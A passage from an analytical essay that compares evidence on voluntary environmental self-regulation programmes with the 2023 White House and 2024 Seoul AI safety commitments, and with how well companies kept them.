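Facilities in the sample had averaged 1.7 one-time releases a year beforehand, and self-reporters afterwards had about 0.35 fewer than the comparison group. Inspectors visited the average facility 0.64 times a year, so a 17% cut in inspections would mean one fewer visit about every nine years. A firm probably wouldn't report a violation for that alone, but it might well do so for the reduced penalty and regard fewer inspections as a bonus.

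All these percentages come from the 2008 working paper. Toffel and Short (2011) published a later version in the *Journal of Law and Economics*. Its abstract reports the same two overall findings, that regulators shifted enforcement away from facilities that reported their own violations and that those facilities' environmental performance improved. It also reports that they complied better with regulations, which the working paper did not measure. The abstract gives no percentages and doesn't mention any difference between facilities with clean and poor records, so the evidence for that difference comes from the working paper.

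Toffel and Short's working paper found no clear evidence that facilities with poor records improved, which is weaker than finding that they did not improve. Its closing line, that self-regulation "can't make a bad apple good", is too strong a conclusion to draw from a statistically insignificant 7% fall. If the two groups had improved equally, a gap in releases as large as the one they found would still occur about 6% of the time. For the gap in inspections, the figure is 2%. The evidence that inspectors treated the two groups differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that the groups behaved differently.

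### Reading a confession against the firm's record

Facilities with good and bad records both disclosed violations, so disclosure alone did not distinguish them. Toffel and Short had considered two ways inspectors might react. Disclosure might change an inspector's opinion of a facility, which would help those with poor records and could hurt those with clean ones. Or inspectors might interpret it according to what they already believed, as a sign of conscientiousness at a facility they trusted and of continued poor compliance at one they did not. On average, the results fit the second account.

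Toffel and Short conclude that regulators were "quite adept" at reading the signal, because they reduced their scrutiny of the group that improved. But the evidence shows this only for groups. An inspector who did so whenever a facility with a clean record reported its own violation would produce the same averages without any skill at judging individual facilities. Clean records were also common, since facilities in the inspection sample averaged only 0.03 violations a year, so self-reporting may have helped regulators mainly to identify the most careful facilities among the many that looked good.

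The reliance on past records is a problem for AI. Inspectors could judge a chemical plant's disclosure of a violation against years of visits and citations. No regulator had a comparable record of AI companies' safety practices when the companies first signed pledges at the White House in 2023.

Officials disagreed about whether disclosing a violation should make a facility more suspect. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag" that called for more scrutiny. One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a facility that disclosed a violation, but another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others. An EPA administrator worried that the agency might appear to be picking on participants.

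The administrator's worry is reasonable, because too much suspicion would stop firms from disclosing violations. But some suspicion is useful, because it makes disclosure risky for a firm with something to hide, since disclosing might prompt an inspection. If inspectors always responded to disclosure with less scrutiny, the worst firms could report a minor violation, such as a late form, to keep inspectors away.

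Stafford found signs that something like this was happening at hazardous waste facilities. Those that reported their own violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards, as in Toffel and Short's study, but facilities with poor records benefited more than those with good ones.

Stafford's theoretical model helps explain why. It builds on work by the economist Winston Harrington, in which a regulator divides facilities into a good group that it inspects rarely and a target group that it inspects often. Suppose the yearly chances of inspection are 20% and 60%. A facility already in the good group has little to gain by confessing, but one in the target group might cut its chance of inspection by 40 points if the regulator responds by moving it to the good group. The least trusted facilities would then have the most to gain from confessing, which makes it harder for regulators to sort facilities.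 Stafford also found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to confess, and suggests that some may do so strategically.

The two studies cover different laws, and Stafford's covers a shorter period, so both could be right. Air inspectors may have judged self-reports by a facility's past conduct, while hazardous-waste inspectors may have given facilities with poor records a second chance. Both studies found that regulators inspected self-reporters less on average, but which facilities benefited most is still disputed.

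### What matching cannot rule out

Matching makes two groups alike only in the features researchers can measure. Toffel and Short could match facilities by industry and enforcement record, but not by the quality of their managers. Their statistical model would remove the effect of management quality if that quality never changed. But if a facility hired a better environmental manager who both reported an old violation and repaired the tanks, the improvement would look like an effect of self-reporting. The two groups had similar trends before the self-reports, which is reassuring, but Toffel and Short checked only two years.

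Regulators can use confessions to predict which facilities will have fewer accidents, even if new managers are behind both the confession and the improvement. But persuading more firms to confess will reduce accidents only if the confession, or the auditing that goes with it, causes the improvement. Toffel and Short's claim that self-policing helps good facilities do better is a causal claim of this kind.

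Inspectors may have been rewarding cleaner operations when they made fewer inspections. Decker (2005), in *Do Regulators Respond to Voluntary Pollution Control Efforts?*, found that in two of four industries, state regulators made fewer inspections at plants that reported lower toxic releases per unit of output. Toffel and Short did not adjust their inspection figures for toxic releases. Inspections might therefore have fallen even if the facilities had improved without disclosing any violations.

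Silence is also hard to interpret. A facility in the comparison group may have found a violation and hidden it, never looked, or looked and found nothing. A fully compliant facility has no violations to disclose, however cooperative it is, so regulators who treated silence as a bad sign would penalise some of the best facilities.

It is also unclear whether firms that confess are especially willing to cooperate. An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), linked self-reporting to recent inspections and enforcement, which suggests that pressure played a part. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, however, compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that regulators had caught breaking the law, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased the policy's use. Large companies used the policy more than small ones, so some of the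 apparent willingness to cooperate may only reflect the ability to pay for an audit department.

### Lighter inspection as part of a bargain

Easing off cooperative firms while watching the others is a form of what Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called responsive regulation, in their 1992 book of that name. The regulator starts by cooperating, relies on persuasion while a firm responds well, and moves to warnings, fines and harsher penalties if the firm does not. Firms have a reason to cooperate because the regulator may otherwise escalate, and a reason to continue because it shows restraint towards those that do. Toffel and Short see the inspection pattern in their data as an example, since the facilities that did not clearly improve got no relief from inspections.

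Regulatory leniency can backfire if it removes the threat of penalties. Guerrero and Innes studied US state laws protecting firms that audit themselves, using data from 1989 to 2003. Laws that granted limited immunity or kept audit findings confidential tended to reduce both pollution and enforcement activity. Broader immunity raised toxic pollution because firms had less reason to prevent it, and this led regulators to inspect more.

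A regulator can also offer to inspect a firm less if it invests in auditing or maintenance. In Maxwell and Decker's (2006) model, from *Voluntary Environmental Investment and Responsive Regulation*, the offer is credible, the investment improves the firm's compliance, and the regulator then keeps its word.

Suppose, for example, that the fine for a violation is 100 and complying costs the firm 40. The firm will comply only if the chance of an inspection is at least 40%. If an investment cuts the cost of complying to 20, a 20% chance is enough, and the regulator can halve its inspections without reducing compliance. If the investment costs 25, the firm wouldn't make it just to save 20 on compliance, but it would if fewer inspections were worth more than 5 to it.

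Toffel and Short object that the model assumes the regulator can observe the investment perfectly. A real firm might set up an audit programme on paper and never use it. In the example, complying would still cost that firm 40, but the regulator would inspect it only 20% of the time, so its expected fine for breaking the law would be 20 and it would break the law. An honest firm that ran its audits badly could violate the law just as often. Toffel and Short see telling these firms apart from serious and competent ones as the main task of any self-policing scheme.

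An inspector cannot easily tell from outside whether a firm's audits are thorough, but can see the violations that the firm reports. A steady run of reports is some evidence that the firm is looking for violations. It isn't strong evidence, because a firm with no audit system can discover a late form by chance, report it and still qualify for the 75% penalty discount.

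## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and two US pollution programmes

Under the Audit Policy, a firm had to admit to a specific violation before it got anything in return. Three other American programmes, the chemical industry's Responsible Care and the government's 33/50 and Climate Challenge, required much less. Firms could join by promising to do better, and in practice nobody punished those that broke the promise.

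### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore suffer for a careless rival's accident, and could do little about it alone.

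The industry's trade association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. This was self-regulation, in that the industry wrote and policed its own rules, and it did not make its promise to the government. But the association expected stricter regulation after Bhopal (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

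Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices for firms to follow but set no results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each firm graded its own progress every year on a form signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to verify the grade. One board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody. Executives from chemical firms made up its board, and antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another.

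### Who joined, and whether they improved

King and Lenox wanted to know whether peer pressure and shared expertise could make such a programme work without penalties. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

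King and Lenox built their measure in three steps, because simply adding up pounds of pollution would have made large plants look bad and treated all chemicals alike.

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
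2. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would emit, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that figure.
3. They averaged the scores of each firm's facilities, giving larger ones more weight.

The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. They were also dirtier than similar firms and worked in dirtier branches of the industry. A regulator that treated membership as a sign of a clean firm would have been wrong more often than one that ignored membership.

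This is what the signalling model predicts when membership requires little of firms and those with something to hide gain the most from a good reputation. There are more innocent explanations. Dirty firms had the most to learn from other members, and King and Lenox note that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

After Responsible Care began, its members improved more slowly than non-members. Before 1990, companies in the trade association had cut their emissions about as fast as other companies. Once the programme was under way, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing attention to them.

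The evidence that members did no better is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies on the small number of firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raise a more basic problem, which is that firms chose whether to join. In their data, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among participants between 1990 and 2000 and by only 2.6% among non-participants. The programme may not explain that difference, because pollution at the firms that joined might have followed a different trend anyway.

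To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if Dow Chemical faced local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the whole company would be more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, even without local pressure there, and any improvement at that plant would be more likely to come from the programme itself. The researchers had to assume that cleaner techniques don't spread between a company's plants, which they tested but could not settle beyond doubt.

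Responsible Care membership did not reduce pollution across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In some versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7–9%, about the same size as the average plant's yearly reduction. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used a larger sample of 3,278 plants. Vidovic and colleagues list it among the studies in which participation made pollution worse.

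### Outside certification

The association added a voluntary peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not check emissions or compliance with the law. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so members were getting credit largely for things the law already required. When Lenox presented follow-up research that year, the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

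The new version also required outside certification, a reform that critics had wanted. From 2005, independent auditors visited members' headquarters and plants, and every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, in a sample of 821 plants, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant average effect on accidents.

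One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. They checked that a company set environmental goals, assigned people to them and reviewed progress, so a company could pass even if its emissions stayed the same.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a similar certificate has apparently worked elsewhere. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also certifies systems and served as the model for the new Responsible Care audits. In the two studies of it that Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic, certified facilities cut pollution more than others did. Another study they cite found no link between certification and lower emissions.

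Responsible Care members did get some regulatory relief. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) examined visits by the federal workplace safety regulator, focusing on planned inspections because accidents and complaints at a facility do not trigger them. Members had fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of being inspected was no lower. Members may have deserved this relief, since worker safety is a different matter from pollution. Still, the regulator was easing off members of a programme in which membership was a poor guide to how much a firm polluted.

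### The 33/50 programme

The government's own programme of the same period had numerical goals. In 1991, EPA asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. Participants had to file a plan, and more than 82% named specific targets, but EPA could not enforce these plans or targets. The agency also promised that participation would be "enforcement neutral".

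*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) tested both the pollution cuts and the promise of neutrality among manufacturing firms. The unadjusted figures were as follows:

| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in a firm's releases, 1991–95 | Down 50% | Down 34% |
| Facilities inspected in a given year, 1989–91 | 32% | 25% |
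| Facilities inspected in a given year, 1992–95 | 30% | 28% |
| Facilities facing enforcement action in a given year, 1989–91 | 5% | 6% |
| Facilities facing enforcement action in a given year, 1992–95 | 8% | 11% |

After adjusting for size, industry and the likelihood of joining, Innes and Sam estimated that participation cut releases by about 45% of participants' 1990 level. They also estimated that by 1995 it had lowered a facility's chance of an inspection by 26% and its chance of an enforcement action by 44%. EPA therefore seems to have rewarded participants, much as Toffel and Short found for firms that reported their own violations. However, the inspection result depends on the adjustments, because the average number of inspections per facility rose equally for participants and non-participants.

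The 45% estimate is probably too high. Participants initially released nearly eight times as much as non-participants, and the model measures changes in pounds. If every firm had cut its releases by a third, participants' releases would have fallen by far more pounds, and some of that difference could have appeared in the model as an effect of the programme. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical firms and, according to Innes and Sam, estimated a reduction of less than 19%.

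Vidovic and Khanna dispute that the programme had any effect, arguing that the apparent effect disappears once the analysis accounts for the general fall in emissions over time. Innes and Sam accounted for this fall and still found an effect, mostly in the programme's first full year. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) also found that participants' releases fell significantly faster than non-participants', although the difference was smaller when the analysis recorded participation by firm rather than by facility.

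A recent enforcement action made a firm about 12 percentage points more likely to join, which suggests that firms joined partly to face fewer inspections. There is less support for the idea that they joined to take credit for cuts they had already made, since participants had cut their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, against 35.5% for non-participants. EPA could infer little about firms' goodwill from their participation, but if the favourable estimates are right, it got cleaner air in exchange for fewer inspections.

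### Climate Challenge: early and late joiners

The Climate Challenge programme began as an attempt to forestall regulation. The Clinton administration was considering limits on greenhouse gases, and electric utilities offered voluntary cuts instead. The Department of Energy openly accepted this aim, writing that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

Each utility chose its own target for 2000, reported its progress every year, and could leave at any time. The department imposed no penalty for missing a target. By the end, utilities and the department had signed 124 agreements, covering about 60% of the industry's 1990 carbon emissions.

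Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared 132 large utilities' carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Participants as a whole did no better than non-participants. But the utilities that signed at the official launch in March 1995, which Vice President Al Gore attended, reduced emissions more than non-participants did, while those that signed between late 1995 and 1998 did not.

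Early joiners depended more on regulators, had already spent more on pollution controls, and operated in states whose politicians favoured environmental laws. They also had a financial reason to sign quickly, since the department had suggested that recorded cuts might earn credit under a future law. Late joiners faced less of this pressure, but staying out was becoming embarrassing. Nine months after the launch, one campaign group named Virginia Power among the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

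Joining late was also safe. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had already pledged cuts equal to 45% of those the United States had promised internationally, so a utility that signed later could share in the success without contributing to it.

The date a firm signed was therefore more informative than the fact that it signed, and early and late signers of the White House's 2023 AI pledge could be compared in the same way. Early joiners were not necessarily acting out of goodwill, though. Delmas and Montes-Sancho attribute early joining largely to pressure, and a utility that had already begun investing in cleaner plants would have found an early promise easier to keep.

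### Entry conditions, checks and penalties

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as the main obstacles to programmes like these. Adverse selection means that poor performers join to hide among good ones. The obvious remedy is an entry condition that poor performers can't meet, but none of the three programmes required a firm to be clean before it joined. The closest thing to an entry barrier was the year or more of negotiation that early Climate Challenge utilities went through, which may partly explain why their membership meant more.

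Moral hazard arises when a firm joins a programme and then doesn't do the work. Outside checks are supposed to prevent this, but Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests they need to cover results as well as procedures. Results also have to be measurable. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law forced chemical plants to publish their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

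A check also needs consequences. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. The institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and credited the regulator, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition than chemicals, so the threat of a shutdown cannot fully explain the institute's success. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also lists outside coercion and impartial evaluation among the features that effective programmes share.

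The 33/50 programme is the main difficulty for this view, because it had no penalties and may well have worked. But participants still faced the threat of enforcement, because EPA could already inspect and fine them under other laws. Firms that had recently been in trouble were the most likely to join.

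## The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises about AI safety to President Joe Biden's administration. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed on 26 July 2024 as it prepared to release its Apple Intelligence features, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration's Commitment for AI Safety*. Wang and colleagues describe the promises as the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments, and later scored all 16 signatories on how well they could show they had kept them.

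### What the companies promised

The July signatories agreed to the following, as set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

1. Red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. Both staff and outside experts would do this, and they would look at weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias.
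2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from hackers and from their own staff. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for example through a "bug bounty" that pays for each report.
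5. Develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a sound recording or an image.
6. Publish a report on every significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, safety tests and suitable uses.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

The last of these commitments is to build useful AI, which the companies would presumably have done anyway. Some of the others could be expensive if a company carried them out fully, but none came with an amount to spend or a deadline.

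The commitments also exempted every product already on the market. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any already released, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company whose models never overtook the leaders' would therefore have had very few obligations. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lowered the threshold for the September signatories to models more powerful than each signatory's own best. That makes sense for a company like Adobe, which was unlikely to build the world's most powerful model.

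No one was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. An uncooperative company could therefore sign about as easily as a cooperative one, which is the condition for pooling, where both types sign.

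The companies said they intended their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House set no end date, and it didn't say who would decide when a new rule was similar enough.

### What each side gained

The commitments gave the administration promises it could announce immediately, while binding rules would take much longer. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action" and said the administration had consulted 20 other countries while developing them. The administration later said the commitments had laid the groundwork for Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden's pledge*.

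The commitments offered signatories no formal benefit, such as an exemption from any rule, lighter inspection or preference for government contracts. They also didn't offer a delay in regulation, since the White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". A company that signed to forestall regulation had fair warning that the administration wanted more rules, though it may still have hoped to influence them.

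The companies probably benefited informally. A year later, Amazon's vice president of public policy, Shannon Kellogg, said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers in Washington and with governments globally, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. It is hard to tell how much of this goodwill came from signing, because Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had already met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, two months before anyone signed. The White House then held another meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request.

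Refusals might have been more informative than signatures, but the September announcement lists no company that declined. Elon Musk's xAI is not among the 16 signatories, although it signed a different set of commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Its absence suggests a refusal only if the White House asked it to sign, which is unclear.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and news reports did not count, so each company controlled its score by choosing what to publish.

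Assessing 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 decisions. Two of the four researchers made each decision independently and agreed 76% of the time, and all four discussed the remaining cases. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, and an official trying to enforce these promises would have had the same trouble.

As part of protecting model weights, the companies promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", a system for noticing when an employee might be stealing secrets. For one of the scoring indicators, the researchers looked for public evidence that each company ran such a programme for its AI models.

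- Anthropic scored 1, because its published safety policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme.
- Meta scored 0. It had said that it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it was doing so.
- IBM and Nvidia scored 0 as well. Both sell related services to customers, but neither clearly disclosed that it used them to protect its own models.
- OpenAI scored 0 because the researchers found no evidence.

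Adding up the 30 indicators gave these totals:

| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The published average for all 16 companies is 52%, though the scores in the table average 53%.

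Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. Those figures count Palantir as a zero, but the researchers' detailed scoring gave it full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. With those marks, the average rises to 23% and 10 companies are at zero. Without the default marks, Palantir's total would fall to 37% and the September group's average to about 43%.

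Watermarking had the highest average score, 92%, in large part because half of the companies had no models that made sound or images and so automatically received all four watermarking points. Those four points were 13% of the 30 available. A company with no such models that had published nothing relevant would have tied with Apple, which does make images and received no watermarking points but earned four points elsewhere.

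### What the scores measure

All 16 companies signed the commitments, and their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. An official who saw only the list of signatories could not have distinguished OpenAI from Apple. The scores do distinguish the companies, but they measure what each company disclosed, which can be quite different from what it did.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies promised to publish information only under the sixth commitment, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score badly. Companies also have a good reason to keep security measures private, because describing the defences around a model may help someone get past them. IBM, for example, sells protection against insider threats, so it very likely has some of its own.

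The scores can also make a company look better than it should. OpenAI received full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. OpenAI also received full marks for red-teaming, largely because of its published report on its o1 model. According to a whistleblower quoted in the Washington Post, the company had rushed internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Both accounts may be accurate, since they concern different models, but the score reflects only the better-documented one.

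Wang and colleagues sometimes gave a company a point even when they knew of conduct that conflicted with the commitment. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to reward any constructive step because the White House had not defined what counted as enough.

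The commitment to publish reports on new models is the best test because disclosure is what the companies promised. On its seven indicators, the July signatories average 76% and the September signatories 61%, a gap of 15 points, compared with 24 across all indicators. IBM and Nvidia, at 86%, scored higher than OpenAI and Microsoft, at 71%. The test is still imperfect because the researchers scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was powerful enough for the commitments to apply.

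The July group did better than later signatories, as early signers did in the Climate Challenge programme, but the signing date may have little to do with it here. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies building the most capable models, and those six averaged 74%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company's business predicts its score better than its signing date does.

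Forum members also earned almost 7 percentage points directly from their membership, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators. Apple scored low at least partly because it had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the other companies had more than 15.

We also can't tell from these scores whether the pledge changed anything, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. The studies of pollution programmes compared participants with non-participants, before and after joining. If the July companies' existing practices fitted the commitments better, as the researchers suspect, the scores may mostly describe what those companies would have done without a pledge. The researchers recommend that companies making such promises publish a report within about six months showing what they changed as a result.

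Of the indicators, sharing non-public information with a government came closest to measuring willingness to cooperate with one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, through separate agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They therefore set themselves apart by taking a further voluntary step that demanded more of them than the pledge did.

### After the change of administration

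The Biden administration had said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but the officials who had collected the commitments left office with Biden in January 2025. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, though nobody formally cancelled the commitments.

In November 2024, Anthropic still listed the White House commitments among its eight voluntary commitments, on a web page explaining how it was meeting them (Anthropic (2024)). By early March 2025 it had removed them, as the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* adds that the company kept a separate Biden-era commitment on AI-generated sexual images. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic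 Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The removal is little evidence of whether Anthropic changed its safety work, but it shows how easily a company can stop advertising a promise once the government that wanted it has left office.

It is now debatable whether the 2023 commitments still apply. By July 2026, Anthropic was publishing one document to comply with California's AI safety law and other rules, and another that it described as its voluntary safety policy. Some regulations thus cover some of the same issues, so a company could argue that the condition for ending the commitments has been at least partly met. Trump's White House collected a separate set of promises in September 2026.

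Wang and colleagues report no case of a government rewarding a company for a high score or penalising one for a low score. The Biden administration could not have responded to the scores, because Wang and colleagues published them only in 2025, after it had left office. It also had no monitoring of its own to show which companies were keeping their commitments. The White House did praise companies for joining, but on the day they signed. It welcomed Apple, which later scored lowest, by saying that its signature was "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

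## The 2024 Seoul commitments and what happened to them

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. The White House commitments of 2023 contained nothing so demanding and had no deadline, whereas the Seoul signatories had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

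### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each signatory agreed to take these steps:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
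3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its weights.
4. Continue with a model only if the company judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if nothing can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Tell the public how it is doing all this, unless the information would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the benefit.

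The fourth step, the promise to stop, could be extremely expensive, because a company might have to abandon a model after paying to train it. But each company decides how much the promise constrains it, because it sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". The text provides for no inspector or penalty. A company may also let its approach to any of these steps "evolve", as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

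### Who signed and who published

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first 16 signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. By March 2025 four more companies had joined: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

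In August 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks of the kind the commitments describe, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Joining required little of those three companies, since they had already done most of the writing. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the commitments would promote practices like the framework her company had adopted the year before.

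By March 2025 METR had counted 12 companies with frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The deadline therefore probably had some effect. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

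The total was still 12 in December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development, which makes it hard to show later that a company broke its word.

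The most recent check, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, covers only nine companies. The institute collected evidence up to June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to grade each company's safety practices on a scale where 4.3 is an A+.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
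| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | 0.33 |

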